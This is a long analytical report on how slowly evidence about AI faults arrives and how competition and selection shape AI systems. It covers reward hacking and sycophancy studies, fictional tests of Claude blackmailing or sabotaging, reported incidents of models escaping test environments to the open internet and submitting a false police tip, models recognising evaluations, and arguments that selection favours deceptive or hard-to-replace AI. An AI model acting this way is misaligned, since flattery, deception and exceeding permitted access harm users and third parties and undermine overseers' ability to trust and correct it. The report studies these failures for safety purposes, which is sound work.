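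A system trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that looks up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues offered MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and didn't recommend it for the models of early 2025.

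Their advice on simulated outcomes seems to contradict *RLHS*. In another loan experiment, they based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to that tone. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on its results.

The two experiments differ in which signal was wrong. In the shop, the outcome was what the customer wanted, but her forecast was easy to manipulate. In the loan task, the measured outcome rewarded discrimination, but the summary score at least didn't. A restaurant owner has a similar choice in how she pays her cook. If she pays him based on next year's revenue, he may raise it in ways she would hate. If she pays him based on her own opinion of each dish, he has no reason to do that, but he'll learn to cook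 whatever impresses her at the tasting, and he won't serve anything she can't imagine selling.

### From reward to motive

These experiments show which behaviour a score favours, but a trained model could behave that way for several reasons. The shop chatbot that invents features might be aiming for high ratings, trying to please the customer, or following a habit of answering "yes" to questions about features. All three would have earned the same reward in training, but they would lead to different behaviour in some new situations. If a customer said she wouldn't be leaving a rating, a chatbot aiming only for ratings would no longer have a reason to lie, but one with the habit would keep saying yes.

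Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people were wrong to expect trained systems to aim for reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the system doesn't necessarily come to value reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Another essay, *Two notions of a goal*, makes a related distinction between the states an agent tries to bring about and the measure of success that shaped it. Only the first still guides the agent's behavior after training ends.

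*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. This is clearest for systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner clarified that his essay concerns methods, including PPO, that adjust a policy without such planning. Other critics cite reward hacking as evidence that language models do pursue reward. But reward hacking alone can't settle this, since training would strengthen a habit of cheating whether or not the model was pursuing reward.

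A model's behaviour can be wrongly attributed to the score used in training. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. Under ordinary RL, the model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Someone who knew only the intended scores would have concluded that a penalty had taught the model to hide the information.

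When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering vulnerable users, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for them. This doesn't settle why it gave the advice. The model may have been trying to help but had badly distorted judgement, or its explanation may have had little to do with what produced the answer. The researchers cautioned that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

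A more practical approach is to vary the reasons given in the training data and see how the model behaves in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. Training it to imitate about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

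The researchers got the same result with about 3 million tokens of conversations that didn't resemble the tests, compared with 85 million tokens of examples that did. In these conversations, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on them also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

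The first two sets of examples showed the same good behaviour but had very different effects. This supports the idea that training a model on the right behaviour may not determine how it behaves elsewhere, and that the reasons given for that behaviour can help determine this. The evidence is about behaviour and doesn't directly show what the model wants. Most of these comparisons used imitation instead of reward, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations in RL. They don't claim that explaining the reasons would stop a model from learning to exploit a bad score, and they still think the rewards must be consistent with the behaviour they want.

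## What the record of released AI systems shows about lag

Developers of released AI systems can rarely vary their feedback as neatly as researchers can in an experiment. But some have published dated accounts of faults that let readers work out how long each one took to be discovered. In the cases below, discovery took from three days to more than six months.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained its faulty GPT-4o update twice. On 29 April 2025, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second, which OpenAI published on 2 May.

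The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Training favours flattery only if users' ratings make up more than a third of the total score. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to users' ratings would both look safe when tested alone, but together they would make training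 favour flattery.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial in which different users get different versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

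OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the old version, and this took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings, the fastest feedback, favoured the fault. The testers also raised doubts before the release, but these were vague, and OpenAI gave them less weight than the numbers. The company's first explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, is therefore incomplete, because it had also overruled a useful warning that arrived in time.

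OpenAI worried that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Feedback on what happens to people who follow such advice was the slowest to arrive. Four days is long enough to notice that a chatbot flatters everyone, but too short to find out whether someone regrets leaving a job.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed, though the controlled experiments on user ratings make it a plausible cause. It is also hard to judge from one case how far a company should trust its testers, and OpenAI didn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

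OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some releases it might add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model first. These changes mostly broaden the feedback OpenAI gets before release.

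OpenAI's other promise, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, is harder to keep. The company was making a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. A user who reported her satisfaction after six months would have used three or four versions by then, and her answer wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

### How long other faults took to find

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out. Anthropic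 thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The model's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

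Anthropic stopped the testing process when it found the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The process could presumably have repeated the mistake during the ten weeks before that. Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It was also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. A training change like this affects only later models.

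A more serious set of incidents had come to light in July. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during such tests. Anthropic dated the earliest to April.

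PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reported that the review had missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic disclosed in September. By then the company had searched 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but that someone had set up the connection wrongly.

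| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April | 27 April |
| Claude network incident | January 2026 | After 30 July | September | 23 July, when all such tests stopped |
| Three more network incidents | From April 2026 | 23 July | 30 July | 23 July |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October to police, 9 October to public | 28 September |

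ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and any of them who received the faulty update could see the flattery and complain. In the Claude cases, most of the people affected didn't know that an AI model was involved. Transcripts recorded each action as it happened, though, so Anthropic could have found the actions the same day if a person or program had been looking for them.

This kind of lag is therefore fairly easy to shorten. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors the company's tests in real time. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action before it takes effect and alerts a person. But faster detection helps only with faults that someone has thought to look for. The program probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, since that task required internet access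 and Claude didn't escape the test environment.

### Faults missing from the record

These lags all come from faults that somebody found, so they probably understate how long faults usually last. Suppose half of a company's faults are found after one month and the other half after three years. At the end of its first year, the company will know only about faults of the first kind and will calculate an average lag of one month, when the true average is 18.5 months. Anthropic's first search found incidents up to about four months old, and its wider search found one that had gone unnoticed for at least six months, which fits this pattern on a small scale.

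The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. Anthropic began its review because of what happened at OpenAI, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose. Outsiders occasionally notice incidents too. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that Transluce, an independent AI lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that seemed to be linked to OpenAI.

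Searching transcripts can find only actions that look wrong in a transcript. If someone slowly loses her friends because of a year of flattering advice, there may be nothing alarming in any single conversation. Case reports can't show how common such harm is.

### Results about last year's models

Some evidence comes slowly because people have to do months of work to produce it. AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could help beginners carry out dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stand in for building a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without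 it.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. The available models changed during the trial. GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the 39 sessions, so participants could use it for only the last twelve, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out on day 35, so they could use it for only the last five.

Developers released more models while the researchers analysed the results. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-5 could complete programming tasks that take a person three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Programming is very different from laboratory work, so a new trial might still have found little benefit. But the old trial couldn't show whether the newer models would help, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate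 the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

Computer-based tests are quicker but can produce different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests like these leave out hands-on skill and how hard it is for beginners to spot wrong answers. In their own trial, participants with and without AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

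The laboratory result was also coarse. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers examined. Their combined estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Measuring intermediate steps made the trial more informative, much as finer measurement does in training, but it can't show that people who got further would eventually have finished.

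Slow studies can also become harder to run as the technology spreads. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began a second study of how AI affects programmers' speed. It enlisted 57 developers and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. In February 2026, METR reported that recruiting and keeping participants had become harder as more developers adopted AI tools, presumably because fewer were willing to work without AI (METR, 2026).

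### Stopping a model before release

Tests before release can catch a fault before it affects any user. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Astra reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. By contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite some testers' unease about its behaviour.

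Even this feedback comes after the developer has paid for the training. In 2026, Google also abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had presented in May and planned to release in June. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* cites an analyst's estimate that training a model of similar power can cost up to $400 million. A developer that finds a fault halfway through training can save some of that money.

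Tests before release are also less useful if a model can recognise them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz wrote that Google's latest flagship was also much more aware of tests than before, but that the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed.

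If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results may arrive promptly and describe the test accurately but overstate how well the models behave in ordinary use. A restaurant critic has the same problem if the waiters know her face, because other diners may get a worse dinner than the one she reviews. Developers of such models will have to learn more from what happens after release, when feedback is slower and mistakes affect real people.

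### A fixed lag and a faster cycle

For evidence about AI models, a useful way to measure lag is to count the new generations that appear in the meantime:

generations behind = feedback lag ÷ time between generations

If evidence about a model takes a year to produce and the developer builds a new generation every six months, the evidence arrives two generations late. If the developer speeds up to one every three months, it arrives four generations late, even though the researchers are working as fast as before.

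Epoch AI keeps a list of successive leading models. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, it includes seven between 13 May 2024 and 27 February 2025, or one every 48 days on average. At that rate, about five would have appeared between the start of Hong and colleagues' trial and the date of their paper.

Training cycles inside a company can also be short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic therefore completed at least one new model, and perhaps all three, between Claude's false tip and the day the company told the police.

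Some evidence is still useful when it arrives late. A gap in a test's instructions affects every model given the test, so finding it after three generations of models still helps with the fourth. Evidence about what a model can do becomes outdated much sooner.

Researchers can keep up only by shortening the lag in proportion, and parts of it can't shrink much. Hong and colleagues spent 57 days on laboratory work and 180 on analysis and writing, so their paper came out 237 days after the trial began. To halve that total without shortening the trial, they would have had to cut the 180 days to about 62. AI may speed up the analysis, but cells will still take days to grow. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described an even longer lag in a 2026 interview recounted in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. He said that Google's computing capacity at the time depended on decisions he had made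 in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wished they had planned for twice as much.

How much AI development has sped up is disputed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.9 estimate is right, a year-old study of Claude is now about as outdated as a study nearly two years old would have been at the earlier pace.

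METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some models are also unreleased, and Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released ones could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. People outside the company therefore see any acceleration late.

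The speed-up may also be uneven. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures across the field, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes an October 2026 report in which Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. An index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power. About six weeks later, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent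 gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

The two companies' figures are closer than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster after April, which matches the low end of what METR thought possible for Anthropic. The speedup wasn't statistically significant, which could mean that little had changed or that about six months of data was too little to tell. DeepMind can find out by waiting for more results, but it will keep training new models in the meantime.

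## Competition among AI developers as a selection process

Faster development leaves less time to check each model, and a developer that takes the time anyway may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some researchers think this competition will favour AI systems that are good at spreading and gaining influence, whether or not anyone wants such systems. Others reply that people decide which systems spread, and mostly choose ones that serve them.

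### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest version of the first view. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. His argument has two premises.

The first claim is that natural selection will act on AI systems. This requires only that they differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. The second claim is that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be intentional, since an AI agent that becomes awkward to replace will tend to stay in use whether or not it is aware of this.

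Hendrycks expects companies to hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than staff, and to stop checking its work once months of checks have found no errors. He also expects some companies to loosen the limits on their agents. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so it will generally get better results for its owner. Over many generations, he argues, such traits will accumulate, and once AI systems design their successors, people will have little influence over the process.

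The company with the stricter agent may do better if courts often catch lawbreakers and fine them heavily, or if the less strict agent is a poor judge of what it can get away with.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they can't do the same with the neural networks that replaced such programs. Developers clearly gave up transparency for ability, but it doesn't follow that the products became more harmful to use. The comparison is also odd, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

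### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) built an economic model of a similar worry. Firms use machines and electricity to make more machines and goods for people. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything else. Each machine lasts for one period, so one copy per machine keeps the number of machines steady and leaves the rest of the output for people. People can't change the software, but they control the electricity and can refuse to pay for bad machines.

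Suppose an error produces some machines that make 1.01 copies of themselves. If buyers can read the software, the price of these machines can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to give them the electricity to make extra copies, and the fault doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and multiply. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people get no goods.

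Ely and Szentes proved that the same thing happens if buyers can tell machines apart almost perfectly. Let buyers see the number of copies a machine made, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. A sound machine never shows more than 1 + a, so buyers can safely reject anything above that. If they scrap everything they catch this way, a line of machines that each make h copies grows every period by a factor of:

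growth = h × G(1 + a − h)

G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and its probability density falls linearly to zero at both ends of the range. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1.05 copies 12.5% of the time, so its lineage shrinks by a factor of 0.92 and dies out. They catch one that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time, so its lineage grows by a factor of 1.005. A smaller fault gives a smaller advantage, but the chance of being caught falls much faster than the advantage does.

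This depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time and its line would die out. Ely and Szentes exclude that case by assuming the error has a continuous density. Their buyers also judge each machine by a single reading. Someone who averaged the readings of 1,000 machines with the same software would easily detect a 1% excess, because the average would typically be off by only about 0.1%. The model is most convincing as an explanation of how small faults go undetected when each customer checks only her own purchase.

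### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet those conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction, and at present developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

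Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated animal isn't necessarily a safe one, since people also breed fighting dogs. They would share Hendrycks's fears if AI systems had "gone feral", meaning that the systems had begun to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power.

If people select which AI systems succeed, the result depends on what those people want. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that consumers push models towards usefulness and flattery, because satisfied customers help pay for the next version, and that armies want obedience. He finds these pressures "relatively benign" and worries more about the people who give the orders. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts that selection will produce submissive systems, and identifies the danger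 as chatbots that confirm the beliefs of unwell or deluded users.

Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding. He argued that a company under pressure selects whatever keeps it competitive, which may be far from what its staff would choose freely, and that it can't select against a trait a model conceals. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model with a reason to conceal its selfishness must already be selfish, so Hendrycks's argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain.

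That answer seems hasty. The shop chatbots learned to make false claims when they were trained on customers' first impressions, and this result doesn't depend on assuming they were selfish beforehand. Ely and Szentes's machines have no motives, yet buyers still miss their faults.

Selection also protects only the interests of those who do the selecting. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review evidence from experiments and real markets that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. They suggest that a developer could sell agents that are good at this. Shopkeepers would find such an agent useful, obedient and reliable, but their customers would pay higher prices.

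### When selection would favour helping people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some cost to their own spread. They start from the fact that copies of a model share weights and computers, so they can all fail together. People then decide which copies to restore.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reward helpfulness. In an ordinary period, copies of a model that work only for themselves double in number, while copies that help people grow by 50%. In one period out of ten, a failure destroys every copy, and people then restore only the helpful ones. If no copies in a lineage (a model and its descendants) help people, the lineage dies out at the first failure. If all of them help, it grows 38-fold over the ten periods. If 40% of them help at any given time, it grows 79-fold,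 the most possible.

This advantage would disappear if people mistakenly restored half of the selfish copies as well, because the lineage would then grow fastest with no helpful copies. Lo and Zhao also find that the advantage can vanish if AI systems learn to restore themselves, and that selection may favour too little helpfulness for people to survive. Checking which systems deserve restoring also takes effort, and since everyone benefits from the result, each person would rather leave it to someone else.

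In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If a system can win more computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate it, selection favours deception along with ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but models can also exploit a faulty test, as one model did by learning to write "python" in every answer.

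### Whether AI models meet the conditions for cumulative selection

These models mostly assume that selection has time to produce adaptations. Yudkowsky doubted this for corporations, because they don't copy themselves accurately or often enough. AI models come closer to meeting both conditions. The table gives this report's own assessment, not a published finding.

| Condition | How far AI models meet it |
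|---|---|
| Variation | Well inside companies, which test many versions; poorly between them, because there are few |
| Differences in uptake | Well: some models have far more users than others |
| Inheritance | Perfectly for copies of a model, partly for its successors |
| Frequent replacement | Well: a new leading model has appeared about every seven weeks |
| Many rounds | Poorly so far for major generations |

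Inheritance is the most complicated of these. A copy of a model's weights is exact, while a new generation of a model usually keeps much of the old one's training code, data and tests, and the staff who chose them. Traits also pass between companies through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Lo and Zhao count this as a form of replication. The model being trained can pick up the other model's style, skills and mistakes, though its developer may later train some of them away.

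Boudry and Friederich note that sharing of this kind makes technology less like biological evolution, in which traits pass mainly from parents to offspring. Sharing spreads a good idea faster, but it also weakens selection among companies. If competitors can copy a safety method or a harmful trick within months, the company that invented it gains little lasting advantage.

The number of rounds limits what competition between AI developers can have done so far. If a major generation of models comes out every six months, ten years allows 20 rounds. A trait that spreads 3% faster than its alternative in each round would go from 10% of models to 17% in that time. One that spreads twice as fast as its alternative would pass 90% in seven rounds. Competition can therefore spread a trait with a large advantage quickly, but small advantages have had little time to add up.

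There are also very few developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades nine leading developers on safety, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Picking one winner out of nine gives at most 3.2 bits of information, while a model reflects many thousands of decisions. The companies also differ in so many ways that a trait can easily correlate with success by chance. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

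Selection within a company is much finer-grained than selection between companies. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems is gradient descent on a training objective. Markets probably shape AI models mostly by influencing what developers train them to do.

### What customers and leaderboards see

Customers learn a model's price at once and can judge many of its answers within minutes. They have more trouble noticing when the model's advice turns out badly a year later, and they may never hear about harm it causes to other people.

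Leaderboards turn quick impressions into a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time when the two are compared.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck this allows, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

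In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. They estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. They also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulation is a weak basis for any figure, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

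The experiment with identical copies gives a better idea of the effect's size. Its margins of error imply that a score was typically wrong by about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would be rated roughly 22 points too high. More votes would reduce this excess, which is consistent with the operators' lower estimate. The operators promised that if more than ten versions were tested in parallel before release, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

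New votes remove the effect of luck on a ranking, but they still favor a version that is better at winning short comparisons than at anything else. Singh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to win such comparisons. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Still, a developer that wants to climb a ranking has reason to collect such data, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

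### Investors, courts and regulators

Investors can keep a developer going long before its profits show whether it made good decisions. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to its securities filing. The loss was only about 3% of revenue, but it means the company didn't need to make a profit to survive that quarter. Investors can respond to a safety problem early if they expect it to become expensive, but few of them can inspect a model.

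Courts act on harm that has already happened. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened about four months earlier. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment will take longer, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved.

Regulators can act sooner if the law lets them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum is about $2 billion. The power to keep a model off the market may matter more, because it takes effect while the model is still worth selling.

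### Whether competition erodes safety or rewards it

Several developers have given up limits that their competitors didn't share. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Hendrycks's argument predicts this, but changes in governments' demands and executives' opinions could also explain it. People disagree about whether military work makes a developer less safe.

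Fortune reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning because the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Competition makes such commitments especially hard to keep, because a company that pauses alone loses business while its rivals carry on.

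Yet Anthropic also came first in the safety index, with a C+, so relatively careful developers can attract plenty of customers. One company is weak evidence, though, and its customers may have come for the quality of its code. As in Alchian's race, a developer can also come first with little effort if its competitors make little effort too. The index mostly doesn't measure harm, either. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises models that customers can modify and fit with their own controls.

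The rankings don't show a uniform decline, since Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it had shelved one model that fell short in alignment tests. So a developer under heavy competition can accept a delay. But the delay also confirms that caution takes time. Because OpenAI released a later model in November, this example doesn't show what the company would do if waiting meant falling a year behind.

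Other industries became safer while companies competed. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

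Airlines had another advantage because a crash kills their own customers and everyone hears about it the same day. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes a customer's files, she notices and may cancel her subscription, so developers have good reason to make their agents reliable. But she has no such reason to leave if the agent breaks into somebody else's network. She may even prefer a chatbot whose flattery is bad for her. The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* often chose the more persuasive message without being able to check its facts. Competition probably improves safety where failures quickly hurt the paying customer, and erodes it where they hurt other people or take years to appear.

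### Making developers pay sooner

Liability, insurance, testing before release and incident reporting could each make a developer feel the cost of late or distant harm earlier.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, but a distant and uncertain payment may not change its decisions. Suppose skipping a test saves $5 million and creates a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm in five years. The expected harm is $20 million, so the test is worth doing. But suppose a court would hold the developer responsible only half the time, and the developer could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt. Its expected payment is then only $2.5 million, and it saves money by skipping the test.

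If the law required insurance for the full $2 billion, an insurer who knew about the skipped test would add about $10 million to the premium. The developer would have to pay this now, so it would do the test. However, the 1% is hard to estimate. Even if nine developers operated for five years without causing a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% per developer per year. Insurers would have to rely on inspections and smaller incidents, and could easily set premiums too low.

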